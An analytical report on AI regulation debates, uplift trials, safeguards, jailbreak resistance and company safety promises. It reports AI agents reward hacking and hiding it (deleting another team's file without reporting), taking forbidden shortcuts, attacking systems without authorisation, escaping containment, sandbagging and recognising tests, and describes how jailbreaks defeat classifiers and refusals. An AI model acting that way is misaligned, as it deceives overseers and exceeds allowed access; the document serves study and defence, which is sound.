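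A large company's support for a rule is weak evidence for or against it, since the same rule could both prevent disasters and keep out competitors. Whether the rule would also constrain that company is more informative. For example, a test that Anthropic's own models might fail is harder to dismiss as self-serving than a filing fee that Anthropic can easily afford.

Rules can also be out of date by the time they take effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow to act. Legislators can make the rules faster to change by letting an agency update the technical standards, as New York has done. But this also lets companies lobby a small group of officials, with less publicity than in a legislature.

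### Light regulation and resilience

Sacks and the Cato Institute want fewer restrictions on development, partly because they think delay would do serious harm. The administration's concerns include losing the AI race to China, which Trump says has no "second place". Cato's scholars put more weight on the burden of conflicting state rules and the benefits consumers would lose. These arguments are strongest against rules that slow many harmless uses to prevent a few minor harms, and weaker against a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, since that test would affect only a few models.

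By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools much more slowly than laboratories invent them. This would give people time to notice problems and respond. They also doubt that developers can make a model that is impossible to misuse. For example, whether an email is marketing or part of a fraud depends on the sender's purpose, which may not be clear from the information given to the model.

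Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put resilience before control of the models. Defenders would use AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers could use AI to exploit them. Governments would improve disease surveillance and the screening of DNA orders to protect against engineered pathogens. These defences work even if the attacker uses an open-weight model with no safeguards. Restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society badly exposed if one of the restrictions failed.

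Some people who want stricter control of models support the same defences. Verdict reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have signed a letter asking for a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders. A government could easily pursue both resilience and regulation, which compete mainly for political attention.

Relying on resilience alone is riskier. Software companies can send out a repair within days, but hospitals may take months to install it, and a vaccine takes even longer. Slow adoption of AI by ordinary businesses offers little protection, because an attacker needs only one capable model. It is also unclear what resilience would mean against AI agents that were trying to avoid human control. Narayanan and Kapoor propose ordinary security measures, such as limiting what an agent can access, but these work only if the agent cannot get past them.

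### A pause and the problem of verification

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks today's models are useful to study, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He has also become more worried, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in a recent OpenAI incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

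Amodei wants progress to slow while training continues. MIRI wants governments to halt the most advanced development by international agreement, because it doubts that a year or two would be enough. Either policy would delay medical and economic benefits, and some people would die of diseases that faster progress might have cured. The extent of this harm depends on how much a slowdown would delay useful applications, many of which need only existing models.

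The usual objection is that China would continue. The Council on Foreign Relations considers Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex form of arms control. Asked in September about cooperation with China, Trump said he had not wanted to do anything "because we're leading". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that when one country races, the other becomes more likely to race too, and both then face more risk for a smaller advantage than they expect.

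Even two willing governments would have to check on each other. Anthropic says that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". But the largest runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are easier to find than software. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later compare these copies with the developer's account of its work.

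Such a system would need a nearly complete register of advanced chips, and countries would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret buildings. It could also miss progress that does not require a large training run. If researchers kept finding more efficient methods during a pause, AI abilities could jump when it ended. Inspectors could limit the danger of revealing who is ahead by reporting only whether each developer had kept to the agreement.

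### The facts in dispute

Better evidence on a few factual questions would change the strength of each position.

| Question | If yes, a stronger case for | If no, a stronger case for |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies keep costly safety promises when a rival is close behind? | Self-rule | Binding regulation |
| Can testers reliably find a model's dangerous abilities before release? | Licences and audits | Resilience, or a pause until tests improve |
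| Would a company's owners lose enough in a disaster to pay for preventing it? | Liability | Binding regulation |
| Can public defences improve as fast as attackers' tools? | Light regulation | Controls on models, or a pause |
| Can inspectors detect a large secret training run? | An international pause | National rules and resilience |

Several positions also depend on whether smaller accidents will come before a catastrophe. Weil's punitive damages require such accidents, and light regulation leaves more problems to be corrected after something has gone wrong. If the first serious failure could kill thousands of people, only measures already in place would help.

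## Experiments on dangerous abilities and on safeguards

Experiments can partly settle two of these disputes: whether testers can find a model's dangerous abilities before its release, and whether its safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. Researchers have also begun to measure how often AI agents break rules without being told to, which is relevant to the risk of people losing control of AI.

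### Benchmarks and uplift trials

The cheapest test of a dangerous ability is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks given to a model and often to human experts too. Models have already overtaken experts on biology benchmarks. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave models and specialists questions about failed laboratory experiments. The specialists averaged 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

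A model may answer virology questions well even if a novice can't turn its advice into a working experiment. Uplift trials directly test how much AI helps people do such tasks. Researchers give one group AI and the internet and another group only the internet, then compare their results on the same tasks. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups should be similar in skill.

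The results depend heavily on the kind of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems they solved at a computer. AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for a laboratory procedure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory.

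| | Zhang and colleagues | AISI | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57 novices | Non-experts | 153 novices |
| Task | Problems from eight biology benchmarks | Write a protocol for recovering a virus | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks |
| Models | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others of mid-2025 or earlier | Frontier models of 2025 or earlier | Leading models of mid-2025 |
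| Result with AI, compared with the internet alone | 4.16 times more accurate | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6%; success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely |
| Range of uncertainty | 2.63 to 6.87 | 2.8 to 7.9 | 0.74 to 2.62 for the typical task |

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The groups were also small, and participants knew whether they had AI. But the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so people with more practice might have gained more.

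The laboratory trial is the largest of its kind. From June to August 2025, people with almost no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks, which included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

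Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though the gap was not quite large enough to rule out chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

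So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual completion rate, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of completion only 36% of the time. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but fairly good evidence that it did not make a typical task several times easier. That matters for estimates of danger because, in a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

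The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. Participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. These omissions make it hard to tell whether the trial understates or overstates the danger.

### What old results show about new models

The models in the laboratory trial are now about a year and a half old. METR notes that developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A null result with mid-2025 models sets no upper limit on what current models can do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

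The finding that benchmarks overstated how much models helped novices in the laboratory will probably hold for longer. Some of the obstacles were manual, such as keeping cells free of contamination, and a better chatbot does not automatically remove them. But the models also recommended wrong DNA sequences and materials, and newer models may make fewer of those mistakes. The gap between benchmark scores and laboratory success could therefore shrink without disappearing.

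Anthropic has tested newer models in smaller trials on paper. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the company's safety report for Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial in which participants made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes with that model's help and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The average was 5.6 with Opus 4.5, which is older still, so some of the differences between models are probably due to chance. By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its next model, Fable 5, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

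Hacking tests show how quickly a finding that AI models lack a dangerous ability can become outdated. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the safeguards on three OpenAI models and had them attack the network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped its twelfth test, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A government that had tested only Sol would have been wrongly reassured about its successors.

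Low scores are even less reassuring if models can recognise tests. By December 2025, AISI had confirmed that some models could deliberately underperform when told to, though it had not found one doing so unprompted. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite efforts to hide this information.

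A made-up example shows how much it could matter if models hide abilities during tests. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and their test detects the ability 90% of the time when the model tries its best. If the model passes as safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 4%. But if there is also a 20% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and hide its ability, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises to 11%.

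A high score is harder to fake than a low one, although a model can sometimes cheat to get it. Uplift trials may also be less vulnerable to faking than benchmarks, since a novice asking for help over eight weeks looks much like an ordinary user. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the results of quicker tests. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a frontier developer, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

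### Safeguards and the safety margin

Anthropic's Fable 5 combines the main kinds of safeguard against misuse. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds safety classifiers. To limit access, it offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and, with some safeguards removed, to vetted organisations as Mythos 5. Anthropic said at the launch that it also keeps records of all use for 30 days so that staff can look for attacks spread over many requests.

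To build a classifier, Anthropic writes rules defining allowed and forbidden content, prepares training examples based on those rules and trains a small model on the examples. When the classifier detects a forbidden request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, and the user receives a notice.

The difficult part is deciding where to draw the line. For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

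- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
- high-risk uses that can be legitimate, such as an authorised attempt to break into a client's network;
- low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other tools already find;
- harmless uses, such as ordinary debugging.

The classifiers are meant to block all requests in the top two groups. By design, they also block many low-risk requests and some harmless ones. Anthropic calls this the "safety margin". Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so a dangerous request that looks slightly safer than it is will still be blocked.

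A wide margin can stop professionals from using a model for much of their work. Fable 5's classifiers were active in fewer than 5% of sessions at its launch in June 2026, but they blocked almost every biology question. In August Anthropic narrowed them, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Students and doctors benefited most. Fable 5 still did not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use it for much of their work.

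Some blocking of harmless requests is unavoidable because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose 10 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones. It will block about 10 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in a thousand will be harmful, so a company cannot treat every blocked user as a suspect.

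Widening the margin quickly increases the number of harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one stopped. If the company caught 99.9% of harmful requests by wrongly blocking 5% of harmless ones, it would block another 40,000 harmless requests per million and stop one more harmful request in about every 11 million. That might still be worthwhile if the extra request could lead to a pandemic, but it would not be if the request could lead only to a minor fraud.

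### How well the safeguards resist attack

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But the best-protected models were becoming much harder to break. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past the biology safeguards of one leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A novice would probably have taken far longer.

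Protection was much weaker outside biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported that getting past safeguards took about five hours of work for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Safeguards improve when companies spend time and money on them, and a more capable model can easily be less secure.

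By May 2026 some hacking safeguards also took hours to break. AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Hours of expert work may become a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that could produce universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. Some attackers may eventually need more computing power and less skill.

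Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the model's safeguards against use for hacking. They found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. If every hour offers the same chance of success, then by the rule of three, 1,000 hours without one is still compatible with a success every 333 hours, which is less than a week's work for a team of ten. The safeguards withstood attack for much longer than 10 minutes, but the result does not rule out that a well-funded attacker could break them.

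The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic fixed the weakness that led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal. Anthropic reported that the center's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but gave no figures from their tests. In Anthropic's own tests, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also wrongly blocked ordinary programming requests more often than before. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block techniques not yet reported.

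Many models will answer dangerous questions without any jailbreak. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) contains 398 biology questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. Their organisation, SecureBio, tested 52 models on these questions. The least cautious refused fewer than 10% of the dangerous questions, and the most cautious refused almost all. Every model answered at least 75% of the harmless ones, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. The most cautious models wrongly refused more harmless questions, but mostly those closest to dangerous subjects.

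A model can get better at refusing dangerous questions without becoming less useful. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved its refusal of dangerous questions by almost 30% without refusing more harmless ones. Two other companies' models became more permissive over the same period, so a good test result can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

Refusing a plainly worded question is also easier than recognising a disguised danger. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on biology tasks, some with a hidden hazard. The models often missed the hidden hazards but refused safe tasks that contained alarming words. This weakness leads to both missed dangers and false positives, so widening the safety margin would not fix it.

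### Repeated attempts and layers that fail together

A safeguard that usually works can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one past it.

The security start-up Gray Swan publishes comparable failure rates for real models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of its safety tests that began in December 2026. In these tests, one jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 210 tries for a 95% chance of success with Astra and about 50 with Neon. Even when a jailbreak succeeds, the model's answer may not work in practice.

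Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and each failure gives the company a chance to notice them. Suppose each blocked request has a 10% chance of getting the account closed. With a 1% miss rate, the attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is only about 9%, compared with near certainty if tries were unlimited. Reviewing logs can therefore add a lot of protection, provided the attacker cannot simply open another account. But the company would need more evidence than a blocked request before closing an account. In the earlier example, with 10,000 harmless requests blocked per million, this policy would close the accounts of up to 1,000 innocent users.

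Layers can share a weakness without always failing together. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if the same trick defeats all three in 5% of attacks, about 5% get through, 50 times as many, even though each layer still misses only 10%. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change the total, while an independent one that also missed 10% would cut it to about 0.5%.

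Trained refusals and classifiers both rely on the conversation, and misleading wording can defeat either one. Identity checks and DNA order screening use different information, so they are more likely to catch what refusals and classifiers miss. This is a reason to fund a different kind of safeguard before adding another classifier, but testers would have to attack the whole system to find out how often its layers fail together.

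### Safeguards on open-weight models

Trained refusals are easy to remove from a downloaded model, and the developer's other safeguards no longer apply to it. Davies estimated that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Even without an attack, the best open-weight model in SecureBio's tests refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions.

The most promising safeguard for these models is filtering dangerous material out of their training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (small pieces of text). Safeguards added after training have usually failed within a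 few dozen steps.

These were small models, and someone could still supply the missing information from another source. AISI reached a more cautious conclusion in October 2026, when it tested filtering on open-weight models that work with proteins. Filtering removed the dangerous abilities and preserved useful ones, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training. Filtering seems to make misuse harder without preventing it permanently.

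Strong safeguards on closed models therefore mostly delay attackers. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders could use the delay to repair software or strengthen DNA screening. If they don't, an attacker who can't break a closed model's safeguards may only have to wait for an open model with the same ability.

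### Agents that cheat

Refusals and classifiers mainly protect against people who misuse a model. Loss of control would come from the model's own behavior, so researchers study what agents do when an ordinary task gives them a chance to break the rules.

Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

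| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The large differences show that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour. Google DeepMind has models near both ends of the table, so a company's name is not a reliable guide to how its models behave. Small differences are less informative, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst of the 20 tested, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

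Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, a million similar tasks would involve 8,000 cases of cheating. Most would be trivial, and the rate in everyday work may be lower if Gray Swan chose scenarios where cheating was unusually easy. The larger worry, quoted in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), is that the same tendency will appear where mistakes matter more. An Anthropic study from August 2026 provides some experimental support for this. According to InternetUA, models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways.

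AISI found cheating among stronger models too, reporting in July 2026 that all five frontier models in its hacking tests had taken forbidden shortcuts. When asked afterwards, the models called this wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it anyway. A model's statement that it understands a rule is therefore poor evidence that the model will follow the rule. AISI used another AI model to find the cheating and treats its counts as minimums, because that monitor may have missed some cases.

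A low cheating rate would reduce the risk of losing control of a model, but loss of control also requires that the developer cannot stop the model, which Gray Swan's cheating score does not measure. AISI has tested some of the skills a model would need to avoid being stopped, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model onto new machines. Models' success on these simplified tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025, though they still struggled with the later stages. The Decoder reports that AISI warns cheating could have greater consequences as a model becomes more capable, even if it cheats no more often.

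A model that behaves well in one test may not do so in another. In September 2026 AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra, a close relative of the model with the lowest cheating rate, attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A model could also behave well because it recognises a test, and its low score would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Developers therefore still need to limit what an agent can access and have a reliable way to shut it down, and testers need to attack those controls on the assumption that the agent will try to get round them.

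## Whether companies have kept their safety promises

The leading AI developers have mostly published the safety documents they promised, though some were late. It is much harder to find out whether they did what those documents describe, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### The promises made to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They gave a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised.

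The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. Only Anthropic showed that it had an insider-threat programme. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-made audio and images, is inflated because half the companies made neither and automatically received full marks.

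A company can score zero on a promise it has kept. The companies promised to protect their model weights, not to publish how they did it, and a detailed account could help a thief. A point can also be weak evidence of progress. Meta earned one for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Every question also counts equally, so OpenAI lost as much for showing no insider-threat programme as for doing too little to help citizens understand AI.

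The commitments were vaguely worded, which made them hard to score. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their answers, whereas two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. The results show fairly well which companies document their safety work, but they cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because a company could score well for precautions it would have taken anyway.

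### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the Paris meeting. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve frameworks, so eight of the twenty signatories still had none.

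xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which it promised to replace within three months. The final version appeared in August 2025, about three months late. That same month xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, in violation of its new policy, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog, had spotted the violation by reading the company's own documents. Outsiders could catch xAI this way because it had published both a fairly specific policy and its test results. A company that published less would have been harder to catch.

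Other companies released models before publishing safety reports on them, or without publishing any. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google described the early version as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. When a report is late, people use the model before outsiders can judge the safety tests, even if the company ran those tests before release.

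### An alleged breach of California's law

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for hacking. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

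OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified the matter in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI may well have meant this from the start, but it explained the rule publicly only when it released a model that the stricter reading would have held back. If a court accepted that kind of explanation, a developer could avoid a penalty by writing unclear promises and interpreting them later. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a company that promises something precise is easier to fine than one that promises "appropriate" measures.

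Compliance with the reporting rules is even harder to judge from outside, because incident reports are confidential. It may also be unclear what a company has to report. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that if a foreign state had done the same, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". But the break-in injured nobody, so it would count as a critical safety incident only if it met another part of the legal definition, such as the clause on models that deceive their developers.

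There is little public evidence on whether companies comply with the EU's code of practice. Signatories send their full safety reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, when necessary. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that it has questions about their conduct, but the plan is not a finding against either company.

### Promises that are easy to keep

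A company can have a perfect record because it promised very little, or because it withdrew a promise before it had to act on it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It had not yet faced the situation in which the pledge would have been hardest to keep, so it did not break the pledge, but its record doesn't show whether it would have kept it.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included this change in a list of Anthropic's failings, which the blogger Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. California would probably find it harder to punish the company for breaking an ambitious promise that appears only in a second, voluntary document.

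Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He answered the broader criticism by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and building very strict biological safeguards. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, but thinks Anthropic had to do several of them for other reasons.

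Amodei's examples are evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety while rivals are close behind. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also both reported slowing one kind of training after their agents misbehaved. But the companies mostly made these decisions at the time, under conditions they chose. The decisions are weaker evidence that a company would keep an old promise that had become inconvenient.

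### What METR could check at Anthropic

Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour its developers did not intend. METR reviewed that claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. The reviewers called the exercise "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

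Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives three main reasons for the low estimate. The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm in secret. They are also unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Finally, if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other controls would have a fair chance of stopping it.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but it relied mainly on the first reason. A model that lacks the skill to carry out a catastrophe is fairly safe whatever its goals and whether or not anyone is watching it. METR put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

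The second reason shows how hard it is to rule out misalignment. Anthropic considers severe, general misalignment "very unlikely" based on four arguments: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It says each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could weaken at least two of the arguments at once. Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations.

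METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high before the assessment. Suppose also that the methods indicate a low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low, but 60% of the time when it is high. A result of low risk would then reduce the chance of a high risk only from 20% to 14%. This shows how METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion and still consider its evidence weak.

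If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, the next model will need a new assessment, and eventually the safeguards will have to be good enough on their own.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the danger of AI automating research. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put this risk very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on the report and some non-public material, concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. METR had much more access when it reviewed the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

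Greater access made the evidence harder to publish. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and say where they depended on removed evidence, but readers cannot check most of its reasoning. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research could make the race between developers more dangerous, but withholding the evidence would also hide any weaknesses in the argument.

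Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for readers to trust its word. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR did reject the February argument, which suggests that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. But the rejection does not answer the point about authority, because METR could only publish its objections.

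An outside review can expose gaps in a company's own honest search for problems, even before the reviewers reach a conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models had entered real computer systems, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a group of transcripts that the search had missed. The group contained a fourth incident, from January, the company reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

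An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but even with more access, they still could not say with much confidence whether passing those tests makes a model safe. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to disprove.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

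OpenAI brought in METR to investigate its agents' escape in July, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the three replied a week later with an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

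CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that a "thorough investigation" found the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not say what information it accused them of mishandling.

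The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

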